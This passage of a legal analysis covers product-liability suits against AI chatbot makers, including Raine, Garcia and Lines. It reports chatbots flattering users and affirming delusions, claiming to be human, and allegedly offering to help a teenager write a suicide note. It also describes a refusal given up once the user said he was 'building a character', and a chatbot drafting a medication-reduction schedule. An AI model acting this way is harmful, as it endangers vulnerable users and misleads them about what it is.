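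Estimates like this depend heavily on definitions. *Prevalence of Mental Health Discussions in Publicly Available Generative AI Conversations* (McBain, Zhang et al., 2026) contrasts an AI developer's estimate that 0.01% of messages show possible signs of psychosis or mania with a survey in which 72% of teenagers had used chatbots as companions. The first figure is a share of messages and covers emergencies, while the second is a share of people and includes ordinary companionship. A lawyer could make the problem look very small or very large by choosing which figure to cite.

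None of the three log studies has a comparison group of similar users who came to no harm, which makes some of their findings hard to interpret. For example, the chatbots restated what the user had written in 36.3% of their messages, which the researchers count as a form of sycophancy. Chatbots also do this in ordinary conversations, and without a sample of those, no one can tell whether 36.3% is unusual. Moore and colleagues warn that their labels can't distinguish a delusional conversation from a normal one.

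### Life outside the chat and fictional framing

A transcript leaves out the rest of the user's life. On the last day, Ben's chatbot told him to wait, which was reasonable advice if he had a doctor's appointment the next morning. In *Raine*, Adam wrote that he had tried to get his mother to notice an injury and that she had said nothing. His message doesn't establish what she saw, and she may remember that day differently. Likewise, OpenAI points out that Adam said he had reached out to people, but the parties would have to ask those people to learn what happened.

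Fiction makes it even harder to infer what a user meant. In the *Raine* complaint, ChatGPT offered to help if Adam was asking about suicide for a piece of writing, and added that it was there for him if his reasons were personal. When he asked a more specific question, it first resisted and gave crisis resources. He then said that he was "building a character", and it answered. Someone who read only the last two messages might believe him, but anyone who had read the previous three months of messages would have good reason not to, especially since ChatGPT had suggested the writing explanation itself.

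In the Moore study's logs, several people's fiction gradually became sincere. One user who was writing a screenplay had the chatbot play a recurring character and developed romantic feelings for it. Coders could label the early messages "fiction" and the later ones "sincere", but there may be no single message where the change happened. The researchers repeatedly revised their instructions to help the model distinguish role-play from sincere statements, but it still made mistakes. Companion chatbots will make this harder, because a user may stay in character even when describing real distress.

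## Whether a chatbot is a product, and when its design is defective

A family can rely on strict liability only if the chatbot is a product. Most products in the case law are physical objects, such as cars and water heaters, and courts have long refused to treat the ideas in books as products. In *Winter v. G.P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people picked and ate wild mushrooms after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms* and became so ill that both needed liver transplants. They sued the book's American publisher and lost. The federal appeals court that covers California held that a physical book can be a product, but the information in it is not. The judges feared that people would hesitate to share ideas if they could be liable for mistakes they had taken care to avoid.

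The *Winter* judges distinguished the mushroom book from aeronautical charts, whose makers other courts had held strictly liable for errors. They compared a chart to a compass, since both are technical tools, and the mushroom book to a book about how to use a compass. They added in passing that software might be a product if it fails to produce the result its makers designed it to produce. A chatbot company can cite *Winter* because its user, like the mushroom pickers, relied on words. The family can cite the same case to argue that the chatbot is a tool that malfunctioned.

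### Product, service or expression

The companies have two ways to argue that a chatbot is not a product. One is to call it a service. OpenAI describes ChatGPT as "a software-based service" in its filings in the coordinated cases, according to the National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The software runs on the company's computers, users access it without receiving a copy, and it writes a new answer for each of them. Strict liability generally doesn't cover services. For example, a patient who sues a doctor has to prove that the doctor was careless.

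Plaintiffs respond that a doctor exercises judgment about each patient, while a chatbot company releases the same model to hundreds of millions of people and usually has no employee watching the conversations. The traditional reasons for strict liability are that a manufacturer can find dangers that buyers can't see and can spread the cost of injuries across all its sales. Both reasons apply to mass-market software about as well as to cars.

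The other argument is that a chatbot's output is expression, so *Winter* protects it. This argument is strongest when the meaning of the words caused the harm, and weaker when the complaint is about a feature that conveys no ideas, such as the sign-up process.

A family can still sue for negligence if a court rules that a chatbot is not a product. K.G.M. won on negligence against Meta and YouTube in March 2026. SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product* describes the verdict as a finding that the companies negligently designed addictive features, and argues that California should extend product liability to such features. But a family that sues only for negligence gives up some advantages that California law offers in strict liability cases.

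### How *Garcia* separated design from ideas

Judge Conway's May 2025 order in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, in the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, is the main US ruling on whether a chatbot is a product. Florida law doesn't define "product", so she looked at the purpose of strict liability and at how other courts had ruled. Several had refused to apply strict liability to ideas. One had rejected a claim that a video game inspired a stabbing, and another had rejected claims over the text and pictures in Dungeons & Dragons books.

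In *Brookes v. Lyft* (2022), by contrast, a Florida trial court held that the Lyft app was a product. A Lyft driver had hit the plaintiff, who blamed the app for distracting the driver. The court reasoned that the claim arose from a defect in the app, not from ideas expressed in it.

Conway then separated Megan Garcia's allegations about content from those about design. The content allegations included complaints about the sexual nature of some conversations and the characters' remarks about suicide. The design allegations were that the app did not confirm users' ages, lacked a way to report problems, gave its characters human mannerisms and did not let users exclude indecent content. She held that Character.AI is a product so far as the claims arise from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app".

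The comparison with Lyft is imperfect because the app could have distracted the driver whatever its messages said, while Sewell Setzer read and answered what the characters wrote. Conway addressed this difference by reasoning that the harmful conversations could happen only because of the alleged design defects. That reasoning lets a plaintiff rely on the conversations in a design claim, and a company that wants another judge to reject *Garcia* will probably challenge it first.

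Lawyers sometimes read the ruling too broadly. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2026* (2026) says the court stressed how the system was meant to interact with users, including through "reinforcement loops". Conway's discussion of product status doesn't mention reinforcement loops or sycophancy. The plaintiffs in the ChatGPT suits rely heavily on both, so they are asking a judge to go further than Conway did. The law professor Eric Goldman doubts that such early wins will last, and suggests in *Addiction Lawsuit Against Character AI Can Proceed* that they may give plaintiffs "false hope".

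### Rulings since *Garcia*

No appeals court reviewed Conway's decision. She refused in July 2025 to let the defendants appeal early, and the case later settled. Character.AI's motion to dismiss a similar suit in Texas was still undecided in June 2025, according to Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*. The settlements of January 2026 ended the cases most likely to produce a second judicial opinion.

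No other US court appears to have decided whether a chatbot is a product. In April 2026, Judge Seeborg let strict liability claims continue in *Lyons*, but he was deciding whether to wait for the state courts, according to Daily Journal. Judge Schulman does not seem to have reached the question in the coordinated ChatGPT cases, and their official title, "ChatGPT Product Liability Cases", is not a ruling on it. In the Florida State University shooting suit, OpenAI also argues that it had no duty to warn, Law360 reports, but the judge could accept or reject that argument without deciding whether ChatGPT is a product.

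Social media rulings are the best available guide to what Schulman might do, and they conflict:

- In *Jacobs v. Meta* (2023), a California trial court held that Facebook, as a platform that connects its users, is more like a service. It did not consider whether particular features, such as the recommendation algorithm, might be products.
- In October 2023, Los Angeles judge Carolyn Kuhl dismissed the strict liability claims in the state's coordinated social media cases but let the negligence claims continue.
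- A month later, the federal judge handling the parallel national litigation declined to treat the platforms as a whole as products or as services. She examined each feature and asked whether it was more like a tangible object or more like ideas.

Kuhl's ruling is probably the most worrying for the families, because she applied California law in a coordinated proceeding much like this one. It doesn't bind Schulman, though, and it helps plaintiffs that a chatbot's replies are written by the company's own model, whereas most of what a teenager sees on Instagram comes from other people. The federal judge's approach would suit the ChatGPT cases better than a single answer for the whole app, because the families' complaints range from sign-up forms to the wording of individual replies.

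### The European approach

The European Union has answered much of this by legislation. Its 2024 Product Liability Directive defines software as a product, and the preamble covers AI systems and software used over the internet, so a company will struggle to argue that its chatbot is only a service. The directive applies to products that reach the market after December 9, 2026, which is also the deadline for member states to write it into national law.

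The directive doesn't remove the problem in *Winter*, however. According to its preamble, information is not a product, and the rules do not cover the content of digital files such as e-books. A European judge may have to decide whether a chatbot's wrong answer is a flaw in the software or just wrong information.

A product is defective under the directive if it lacks the safety that people are entitled to expect or that the law requires. The court must consider the product's foreseeable uses, the needs of the group it is meant for, and its ability to keep learning after release. The harm that can be compensated includes medically recognized damage to psychological health, which could matter to users who survive a delusional episode.

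The rules on proof go further than US law. A claimant who presents enough evidence to make the claim plausible can ask a court to order the company to disclose relevant material, subject to limits for proportionality and trade secrets. The court must presume that the product was defective if the company doesn't comply, if the product obviously malfunctioned during foreseeable use, or if it failed to meet a mandatory safety requirement meant to prevent that kind of harm. If technical complexity would make proof excessively difficult even after disclosure, the court must presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can rebut all these presumptions.

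A transcript could be very useful to a European family early in a case, because it may make the claim plausible enough to get access to the company's files. US plaintiffs already have broad discovery but get no comparable presumption of a defect. The directive does not apply to products already on the market in 2025, so it won't help relatives of people who died that year.

A German court has rejected a company's argument that it was not responsible for its chatbot's false claims because the chatbot was a third party. DLA Piper (2026) reports that the court prohibited the claims and allowed an appeal to Germany's highest civil court. The dispute was about who is responsible for a chatbot's statements and did not require the court to classify the chatbot as a product.

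### California's two tests for a defective design

If a chatbot is a product, the family must still show that its design was defective. California allows two ways to show this, which its Supreme Court set out in *Barker v. Lull Engineering* (1978).

Under the consumer expectations test, a design is defective if the product failed to perform as safely as an ordinary consumer would expect when used in an intended or reasonably foreseeable way. Under the risk-benefit test, once the plaintiff proves that the design caused the injury, the company must prove that the design's benefits outweigh its risks. The jury considers how serious and how likely the danger was, whether a safer design was feasible, what it would have cost, and what disadvantages it would have had for the product and its users. Many other states instead require the plaintiff to prove that a reasonable alternative design existed.

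*Soule v. General Motors* (1994) limited the consumer expectations test. A driver who badly injured her ankles in a collision blamed the way a wheel of her Camaro broke loose and pushed into the floor. The court held that jurors may rely on consumer expectations only if people know from ordinary experience with a product how safe it should be. People know that a car should not explode at a stoplight, but few know how a wheel bracket should behave in a particular kind of crash, so that question requires experts and the risk-benefit test.

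The parents in *Raine* plead that ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary customer would expect, according to *AI Companies Could Be Liable for Violence Inspired by Their Chatbots*. Their strongest allegation is that ChatGPT offered to help a 16-year-old write a suicide note. Jurors don't need an engineer's testimony to decide that a homework tool should not do that, so a few lines of transcript could be nearly all the evidence the family needs to show a defect under this claim.

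The consumer expectations test is much less suited to claims about how a chatbot behaved over several months. Ordinary users have little idea how a long conversation should affect a language model, so a judge could reasonably apply the risk-benefit test instead. Expectations can also fall as more people learn that chatbots flatter their users. A company could then argue that ordinary consumers expect flattery, which would let the industry benefit from having made the problem well known.

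A company whose marketing encouraged people to trust its product will find it harder to argue that they should have known better. Bernard and Hendrix report that the eight states suing OpenAI accuse it of falsely presenting its product as "trustworthy and reliable". Character.AI advertised "AI that feels alive", according to the *Litigation Case Study* by the Center for Humane Technology, a campaign group that supports Garcia's arguments.

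The risk-benefit test considers how the whole design affects everyone who uses it. One user's transcript provides little evidence of those effects, and the company has most of the relevant information. California's burden-of-proof rule therefore helps families considerably, because gaps in the evidence about benefits count against the company.

### The features plaintiffs attack

Plaintiffs repeatedly criticize the same six features in their complaints. For each feature, some questions can't be answered from the transcript and require the company's records or experiments.

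| Feature | What a transcript can show | What needs engineering evidence | Possible safer design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Memory across chats | A reply that uses a fact from an earlier chat | Which facts the model received, and how they changed the reply | Memory off for minors, or used mainly to recognize danger |
| Human-like manner | Claims to be human, or to love or miss the user | Whether training, company instructions or a character description produced them | Regular reminders that it is software, and no claims to have feelings |
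| Sycophancy | Praise, and agreement with false beliefs | What the training rewarded, and how often the model agrees with other users | Tests for sycophancy before each release |
| Prompts to continue | Questions and invitations at the end of replies | Whether the company designed or tested them to lengthen sessions | Fewer closing questions, and suggestions to take a break |
| Weak age checks | The user giving an age or mentioning school | What the sign-up process asked, and any age estimate | Age estimation, with a restricted version for minors |
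| Failure to end dangerous conversations | Replies that carry on after clear signs of danger | What the software detected and what it could have done | Firm refusals on methods, crisis help, contact with a person |

**Memory.** Megan Garcia told the Senate that chatbots capture "a psychiatric profile of our kids". Michael Lines, who survived a suicide attempt in March 2025, makes a similar allegation in Tech Justice Law's *Lines v. OpenAI Foundation*. But memory can also protect people. Lines had told ChatGPT about his bipolar disorder by the fall of 2024. When he wrote in March that he might be "the son of man", a chatbot with his diagnosis in memory had more reason to suggest a doctor than one without it. His lawyers may do better to argue that ChatGPT used its memory to build rapport but failed to use it for safety.

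A transcript can leave out some of a chatbot's most human-like features. Character.AI's characters allegedly stuttered and said "Uhm", which a transcript would show. But Garcia also complained about the dots that appeared while a character seemed to be typing. They disappear when the reply arrives, so her lawyers would have needed a screen recording or the app itself to show them to a jury.

**Sycophancy.** Developers train chatbots partly on people's judgments of which replies are better. People tend to like being agreed with, so the training can reward agreement. OpenAI said that the sycophantic update it withdrew in April 2025 had added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which weakened the main signal that kept sycophancy in check. This explanation is evidence of how a design choice can produce flattery, and the company's quick return to an earlier version shows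 that a less flattering one was available. But Adam Raine's death and Lines's suicide attempt both happened before the update, so their lawyers need similar evidence about earlier versions of GPT-4o, including the one OpenAI went back to.

Lines's complaint quotes a question from ChatGPT: "What do you feel you are being called to do next?" His lawyers call such questions features designed to sustain interaction. The transcript proves that the questions appeared but not why, since a therapist might end a session with a similar question for different reasons. The company's experiments would be much better evidence of the reason. If engineers compared versions with and without closing questions and kept the one that produced longer sessions, the purpose would be fairly clear.

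Age checks are the easiest feature to attack without criticizing any of the chatbot's replies. Character.AI carried an age rating of 12 and over until August 2024. The eight states say OpenAI's ratings, which allowed 12- or 13-year-olds, were part of a false appearance of safety. A transcript helps the plaintiff if it shows that the user mentioned being in ninth grade and the chatbot carried on as before. However, a check that only kept out children under 13 would have made no difference to Adam, who was 16, so his family needs to show that a safer version for older teenagers was feasible. Character.AI stopped offering open-ended chats to minors in November 2025, and OpenAI began estimating users' ages across ChatGPT in January 2026.

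**Ending dangerous conversations.** The Raines asked the court to make ChatGPT automatically end any conversation about self-harm or suicide methods. This would stop the chatbot from giving dangerous information, but it could also cut off a user in crisis. When Anthropic let some of its Claude models end abusive conversations in August 2025, it instructed the models not to do so if the user might be at imminent risk.

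Less drastic designs exist. Rinkerman (2026), in *Allegedly Injurious Chatbot Output In Civil And Criminal Contexts*, quotes OpenAI's announcement of Trusted Contact, introduced in May 2026. An adult can name someone whom OpenAI may notify if its software and trained reviewers detect a serious risk of self-harm. The feature is optional, so it would not have helped a user who never turned it on. A chatbot can also keep talking and urging outside help, as the most persistent one that Nepal and colleagues tested did. But a jury would need evidence that this was feasible in 2024 or 2025.

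Whether jurors hear about later safety changes may depend on whether the chatbot is a product. Federal courts don't allow a party to use such changes to prove a defect, though they may admit them if the company denies that a safer design was feasible. California has a similar ban, but its Supreme Court held in *Ault v. International Harvester* (1974) that the ban does not apply to strict liability claims. If ChatGPT is a product, the families in the coordinated proceeding could use the safety features OpenAI added later as evidence that the earlier design was defective. If they have only negligence claims, they could not use those features to prove carelessness.

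### Why the model's opacity matters less than it seems

In most design defect cases, an expert can point to the part that failed, but nobody can reliably do this with a language model. The National Law Review article quotes Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, who wrote in April 2025 that developers don't know precisely why a model chooses one word over another. The article suggests that the usual analysis of alternative designs may be a poor fit because nobody programmed a particular reply.

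An expert can compare chatbot designs even though it is hard to explain how a model produces its replies. Doctors can establish that a drug causes heart attacks before anyone knows how, by comparing people who took it with people who didn't. Similarly, an expert with access to the model can change one feature, such as memory, run the same messages again and count the dangerous replies. In California the company also has to prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks, so it gains little by saying it doesn't understand its own product.

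### One harmful reply

Suppose a chatbot gives a user months of sensible advice and then writes one dangerous reply. This is better described as a design that produces dangerous replies at some rate than as a problem of content or a manufacturing defect. It looks more like content than design because the obvious complaint is about what the reply said. It also resembles a manufacturing defect, which is a flaw in a single unit that comes out different from the rest, but no unit is faulty here because every user has the same model.

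That rate is hard to measure when it is low. If an expert runs the user's message 1,000 times and gets no dangerous reply, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%, because at that rate there would be a 5% chance of seeing none (0.997^1,000). If users send a million similar messages a week, a 0.3% rate means 3,000 dangerous replies a week. A company therefore can't show that a failure was negligible with a modest number of clean reruns. One transcript can't prove that the failure was common either, but a family may not need to prove that under the consumer expectations test if the reply was so bad that no ordinary user would think it acceptable.

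### A gradual change

According to his complaint, Lines started using ChatGPT in August 2023, and his first request was for a poem about a pizzeria's Labor Day special. For months he used it at most twice a month. OpenAI then introduced GPT-4o in May 2024 and updated it several times. By March 2025, according to the complaint, ChatGPT was describing his belief that he was Jesus Christ as a possible "divine calling".

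When Lines wrote that American Express was recording his call, ChatGPT correctly told him that large financial institutions do this routinely, then added that their mentioning it to him "could be noteworthy". A lawyer would have trouble convincing a jury that this reply alone was defective. The argument that the change was a matter of design rests on the same tendency appearing in hundreds of replies on different subjects.

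But several things changed at once. Lines was diagnosed with bipolar disorder in 2024 and had a manic episode on a flight in February 2025, so the way he wrote to ChatGPT may have changed regardless of how the model behaved. An expert could try to separate these influences by running one of his later messages hundreds of times under different conditions. Suppose the model endorsed his belief in 60% of runs when it had his earlier chats and memories, 20% without them, and 55% when an older version of the model had them. His history with the chatbot would then account for 40 percentage points and the update for five. This result would support a claim about memory and long conversations much better than a claim about the update.

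### A character that a user wrote

On Character.AI, users can create a character by entering a name, a description and a longer definition, then share it with others. If a character written by a stranger harms a teenager, the company can argue that the stranger supplied the dangerous content. Garcia alleged that such characters still depend mainly on the company's programming and training data. Conway, of the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida, repeated this allegation in the order but did not decide how much of a custom character should be attributed to its author.

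The transcript shows what the character wrote but usually not the definition behind it. To find out whether the character's author or the app caused a behavior, lawyers would need the definition from the server log, and then an experiment. Suppose a character insists that it is a real person. If its author wrote "never admit that you are an AI", the author is partly responsible. If ten unrelated characters with no such instruction also insist that they are real, the behavior probably comes from the app. The family may still have a design claim in the first case, because the company could have built software that ignores such an instruction. It also matters under Section 230 that another person wrote part of the character.

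### Wrong medical advice

Medical advice cases are closest to the facts of *Winter* because the harm comes from relying on wrong information. In October 2026, the parents of a woman with epilepsy who died earlier that year sued OpenAI in a California state court. Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT* reports their allegations that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the anti-seizure medication that was keeping her alive, and that it was effectively practicing medicine without a license. A few months earlier, a Florida pastor sued over advice he says led him to put off treatment until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports his allegation that ChatGPT often mixed the advice with spiritual guidance.

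OpenAI could argue that a wrong answer about medication is no different from a wrong entry in a mushroom guide. The parents could respond that a book gives every reader the same information, whereas ChatGPT allegedly produced a schedule for one patient. That makes ChatGPT more like the navigational chart, a tool people use to get a result they can act on directly. This is probably the parents' best argument for distinguishing *Winter*, though a court might still decide that the schedule is only words and not a product.

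The allegation that ChatGPT practiced medicine without a license may not help the parents establish that it is a product. Medicine is a professional service, so the allegation supports OpenAI's claim that it provides a service. The parents can plead the two theories as alternatives. The allegation is more useful for negligence, where they can argue that OpenAI should have met the standards of the profession it imitated. DLA Piper notes that other US suits also accuse chatbots of practicing medicine or law without authorization.

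To succeed on a design claim, the parents should identify a feature that would have prevented this kind of answer. One possibility is a rule that the chatbot explain why stopping certain drugs is dangerous but not write an individual schedule. The transcript could show what the patient told ChatGPT about her condition and whether ChatGPT suggested consulting her doctor. Engineering evidence could show whether OpenAI had such a rule and how often the model failed to follow it. The pastor would have more trouble identifying a missing feature if his main complaint is that ChatGPT misjudged his symptoms, because the fix would be improving the model's medical accuracy.

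### Whether a design claim is really about content

Defendants can argue that many of these "design" claims are really claims about content, and Conway's reasoning is vulnerable to that objection. She wrote that the harmful conversations were possible only because of the alleged defects, but the injuries in *Winter* were also possible only because the publisher sold a mushroom guide without checking who would use it. If that kind of link were enough, a plaintiff could turn almost any complaint about a book's content into a complaint about how the company published it.

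A more demanding test would be whether the company could fix the defect without deciding which ideas its users may receive. Adding age checks or break reminders would easily pass. Rules against giving information about methods of self-harm would fail because they restrict a subject. Correcting sycophancy is a closer case. It doesn't favor one belief over another, since a sycophantic model agrees with whatever the user already believes, but sycophancy looks like content because someone has to read the replies to find it. A less sycophantic chatbot would question a man's belief that he is Jesus as readily as another man's belief that the CIA is following him.

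Families' transcripts contain more evidence about sycophancy and dangerous advice, the claims that are easiest to attack as content, than about sign-up forms and break reminders, which are much safer legally. A lawyer who fills a complaint with shocking quotations may persuade the public but make the company's legal argument easier. Using the quotations to show how a specific feature worked should reduce that risk.

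### What stricter refusals would cost

The companies can also argue that safer designs would harm other users. A chatbot that refuses to discuss suicide could not help a nurse who needs to assess a patient, or a mother trying to understand her son's death. It might also turn away people who are thinking about suicide and have told nobody else. Under the risk-benefit test, the jury must consider these harms.

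OpenAI's estimate implies that about 1.35 million of 900 million users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent in a given week. A detector that correctly flagged 90% of them and wrongly flagged 1% of everyone else would flag about 1.2 million people at risk and about 9 million who were not, so nearly nine in ten flags would be wrong. If a company ended every flagged conversation or called the police each time, most of the people affected would not be in danger.

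The harm from a mistake depends on what the software does next, though. Showing nine million people a short message about a crisis line does little harm, because they can ignore it. A design could respond gently to a weak signal and save stronger measures, such as refusing to continue or contacting someone, for users who have described a plan or a recent attempt. Adam allegedly reported four attempts in two weeks, and very few of the people a detector flags by mistake will have written anything similar. Under *Barker*, OpenAI would have to prove that the burden of even this more selective design on other users would have outweighed its benefits, and it would need data on how those users responded to refusals.

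## Failure to warn users and people at risk from them

A company that can't remove a risk from its product may still have to warn people about it. To win a failure to warn claim, a plaintiff has to prove that the company knew or could have known of the risk, that it gave no adequate warning, and that an adequate warning would have prevented the harm. In California, the danger must also be substantial and not obvious to ordinary users, so a knife manufacturer, for example, doesn't have to warn that its knives are sharp.

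The company's knowledge matters even under strict liability. In *Anderson v. Owens-Corning Fiberglas* (1991), an asbestos case, California's Supreme Court held that a manufacturer has to warn only of risks that were knowable from the best scientific knowledge of the time. A company sued for negligence can also argue that a reasonable manufacturer would have given no warning, but under strict liability that argument is no defense if the risk was knowable.

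According to McGuireWoods, Zane Shamblin's parents allege that OpenAI knew or could have known about the risk of psychological dependency when it released GPT-4o. OpenAI's internal records will be the main evidence on that point. In Allan Brooks's amended complaint, his lawyers stress that he was an ordinary user who had relied on ChatGPT since 2023 for tasks such as emails and recipes, had no reason to think it dangerous, and did not know how OpenAI had changed it by May 2025, when he asked it to explain pi (Tech Justice Law, 2025).

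Brooks's older transcripts could support this. Two years of harmless answers would lead most people to trust a product, and a user can't easily tell that a new version behaves differently. OpenAI can respond that by 2025 everyone knew chatbots make mistakes. But someone who expects an occasional wrong answer may not expect a chatbot to build on the same mistake for weeks.

### When a warning is enough

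Suppose a chatbot agrees with users' mistakes more often as a conversation gets longer. A user named Owen has spent six weeks in one chat about an engine he thinks he has invented, and he is about to put his savings into it. Every 50 messages, he has seen a notice that long chats make the chatbot more agreeable and that he should ask again in a new one. Owen will struggle to prove a failure to warn, because the notice accurately described the risk and gave him an easy way to avoid it. He may still have a design claim if the company could easily have fixed the problem, since a warning generally doesn't excuse a failure to do so.

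The results could reverse if the company had no workable fix and displayed no notice. The chatbot's benefits might then outweigh its risks, which would defeat the design claim, but Owen could still argue that a one-sentence warning on the screen would have prevented his financial loss.

### Notices inside and outside the transcript

When a notice appears as one of the chatbot's replies, the transcript shows how often and when the user received it, and what the chatbot wrote next. But many notices appear in the app outside the messages. ChatGPT, for example, has long displayed a line near the text box saying that it can make mistakes. To prove what was on the screen on a given day, the parties need a photograph or the company's records of each version of the app.

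| Notice | Is it in the transcript? | Risk it describes |
|---|---|---|
| Line on the screen about mistakes | Usually not | Wrong answers |
| Reply stating that the chatbot is an AI | Yes | Mistaking it for a person |
| Crisis-line message | Yes, unless the app displayed it as a banner | The user's own danger |
| Reminder to take a break | Usually not | Long sessions |
| Terms of use | No | Mostly wrong answers |
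| Alert to a parent | No | Danger to a particular child |

A chatbot's replies can undermine a general notice that it makes mistakes. In *Stevens v. Parke, Davis* (1973), California's Supreme Court accepted that a drug company's vigorous promotion could cancel out its printed warnings by persuading doctors to disregard them. Similarly, if a chatbot assures a worried user that it is certain in the same conversation where the notice appears, a jury could find the notice inadequate. The company would object that none of its employees wrote the reply, whereas Parke-Davis chose to promote its drug.

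### Whether a crisis message is a warning

Most crisis messages are weak as product warnings because they tell a user where to find help but not that the chatbot may be making things worse, or that its safeguards may weaken in a long conversation. A medicine label would have the same gap if it told patients to call an ambulance for chest pain but not that the medicine can cause it. The label would be useful, but a patient who read it might get help and then go on taking the pills.

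Crisis messages still help the company on causation. According to McGuireWoods, the Shamblin plaintiffs allege that adequate warnings would have introduced skepticism and prompted real-world help. A company can argue that its crisis messages already urged the user to get that help, and that he didn't. OpenAI's figure of more than 100 referrals in *Raine* supports this argument, even if none of them mentioned a risk from ChatGPT. The plaintiffs' best answer is that the messages did nothing to create skepticism. A user who trusts the chatbot more than anyone else may ignore a hotline number but heed a notice that the chatbot is unreliable.

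Google's defense in the Gavalas case is somewhat stronger here, because Google says Gemini also made clear that it was AI. That addresses the risk that a user will mistake the product for a person, but not the risk that a user who knows he is talking to software will believe what it tells him about the world.

### Terms of use and warnings to parents

OpenAI's terms tell users not to treat ChatGPT's output as their sole source of truth or as a substitute for professional advice. That is a warning of a kind, but few people read terms of use, and a jury may find it inadequate because of where the company put it. (Companies also argue that a user who broke the terms is partly to blame, which is a separate defense.)

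An unread warning can also weaken the plaintiff's case. In *Ramirez v. Plough* (1993), a mother who could read only Spanish gave her baby aspirin without getting anyone to translate the English label, which warned of Reye's syndrome. The baby developed the syndrome and suffered severe permanent injuries. California's Supreme Court ruled for the manufacturer, partly because the mother hadn't read the label, so its contents could not have affected what she did. A chatbot company could argue that better wording in its terms would have made no difference to someone who never opened them. Families would have a stronger argument about where the warning appeared than about its wording.

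When the user is a child, parents may need the warning more than the child does. A company could warn all parents that the chatbot can encourage children to confide in it instead of in adults, or alert individual parents that their own child may be in danger. In September 2025, five months after Adam Raine died, OpenAI introduced parental controls that can send such alerts, but they work only if the parent and child have linked their accounts.

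A general notice is much easier to provide, but it has to reach the parents. Emma used Gemini on a school laptop, so her parents may never have seen a sign-up page. An app store's age rating may be the only notice some parents see, and a rating of 12 and over reassures them.

### Whether anyone would have followed a warning

Some states presume that people would have followed an adequate warning and leave the company to prove otherwise. California courts have generally declined to adopt that presumption, so the plaintiffs in the coordinated ChatGPT cases will probably have to prove that the user would have followed one. This is hard if the user has died. A company will argue that someone who rejected dozens of suggestions to get help would have dismissed a warning too.

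That argument is weaker for a warning at the start. A teenager who opens an account for homework and is not yet attached to the chatbot might take a notice about dependency seriously. The transcript may show how the user responded to other advice. If he wrote that he had booked a doctor's appointment because the chatbot suggested it, he probably listened to cautions. Brooks can testify for himself, but jurors may discount what he says in hindsight. His messages asking whether his discovery was real would be better evidence.

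Parents can also testify about what they would have done if warned, so a missing warning to parents is easier to connect to the harm than a missing warning to the child. A mother could say that she would have removed the app from her son's phone. The company may respond that she knew he was struggling and did not check his chats, and both statements could be true.

### *Tarasoff* and the duty to people a user may harm

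A warning to the user does little to protect someone the user may attack. For example, a warning under Stein-Erik Soelberg's text box could not have alerted his mother. US law generally doesn't require people to warn others about a dangerous third person. Exceptions include cases where the defendant has a special relationship with the dangerous person or helped create the danger.

The best-known example of a special relationship comes from *Tarasoff v. Regents of the University of California* (1976). Prosenjit Poddar, a student, told his therapist at a university clinic that he intended to kill a young woman. He didn't name her, but she was easy to identify. The campus police detained Poddar at the therapist's request but soon released him because he seemed rational. Nobody warned the woman, Tatiana Tarasoff, or her parents, and Poddar killed her. California's Supreme Court held that a therapist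 who determines, or by the standards of the profession should have determined, that a patient poses a serious danger of violence to someone else must use reasonable care to protect that person. This may mean warning the victim, telling the police, or both.

Later law narrowed the duty. In *Thompson v. County of Alameda* (1980), a county released a boy who had said he would kill an unspecified young child in his neighborhood, and he killed one within a day. The same court found no duty to warn, reasoning that general warnings to a whole neighborhood would do little good. Under a California statute, a psychotherapist can now be liable for failing to protect others only if the patient communicated a serious threat of physical violence against a reasonably identifiable victim.

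Mark Stacey, whose wife died in the Tumbler Ridge school shooting, relies on a California case of this kind in his lawsuit against OpenAI. *OpenAI asks judge to throw out Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits* (McIntyre, 2026) reports his argument that ChatGPT played a therapist-like role for some users, including the shooter. OpenAI responded that neither it nor Altman nor ChatGPT is a licensed psychotherapist under California law.

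OpenAI is right about the license, but the *Tarasoff* court based the duty on the relationship. The later statute limits therapists' liability, so a company that isn't a therapist can't claim its protection. Other differences help OpenAI more. A therapist examines a patient in person, is trained to judge danger and can seek to have the patient committed. ChatGPT has hundreds of millions of users, and most of their conversations are never reviewed by a human.

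The comparison with a therapist is stronger when employees have read the conversations and formed an opinion about the danger. Such an employee knows something the victim doesn't and can give a warning by phone. What the employee read and concluded then matters more than whether ChatGPT resembles a therapist.

### The Florida State University suits

In May 2026, the widow of a man killed in the April 2025 shooting at Florida State University sued OpenAI (Martin, 2026, *Lawsuit accuses ChatGPT of helping gunman plan FSU mass shooting*, Associated Press). State authorities had already disclosed that ChatGPT gave the gunman information they considered relevant to the attack. Florida's attorney general had announced in April that he would subpoena the company (*OpenAI Accused of Pushing Stalker’s Delusion Through ChatGPT*, Bloomberg Government). Reese Gourley, who survived the shooting, also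 sued in August (Cross, 2026, *Survivor of FSU shooting files lawsuit against Open AI*).

In September 2026, OpenAI asked a federal court to dismiss one woman's suit over the shooting. According to Law360, OpenAI argued that it had no way of knowing the gunman's plans and no duty to give a warning that might have stopped him.

A transcript can show that OpenAI's servers received a message, but not that anyone at the company read it. The server log records whether the software flagged the account and whether a person reviewed it, but the plaintiff may not have the log yet. She could still argue that OpenAI *should* have known, because the messages were alarming enough for a reasonable screening system to catch. That would be a much broader duty than the one in *Tarasoff*, where the therapist had heard the threat himself.

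Florida law, which probably governs the case, is also less helpful to her. In *Boynton v. Burglass* (1991), a Florida appeals court declined to follow *Tarasoff*, although the state has since required some mental health professionals to report specific threats.

### The Tumbler Ridge suits

OpenAI can't easily make the same argument about Tumbler Ridge, because its own staff reviewed the shooter's account eight months before the attack. In a letter to Canada's AI minister, OpenAI vice president O'Leary (2026) wrote that an automated system detected Jesse Van Rootselaar's account in June 2025, and that human reviewers considered whether she had broken the company's rules and whether to tell the police. OpenAI banned the account but did not tell the police, because it had not identified "credible and imminent planning". It found her second account only after her name became public, and then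 gave it to the police.

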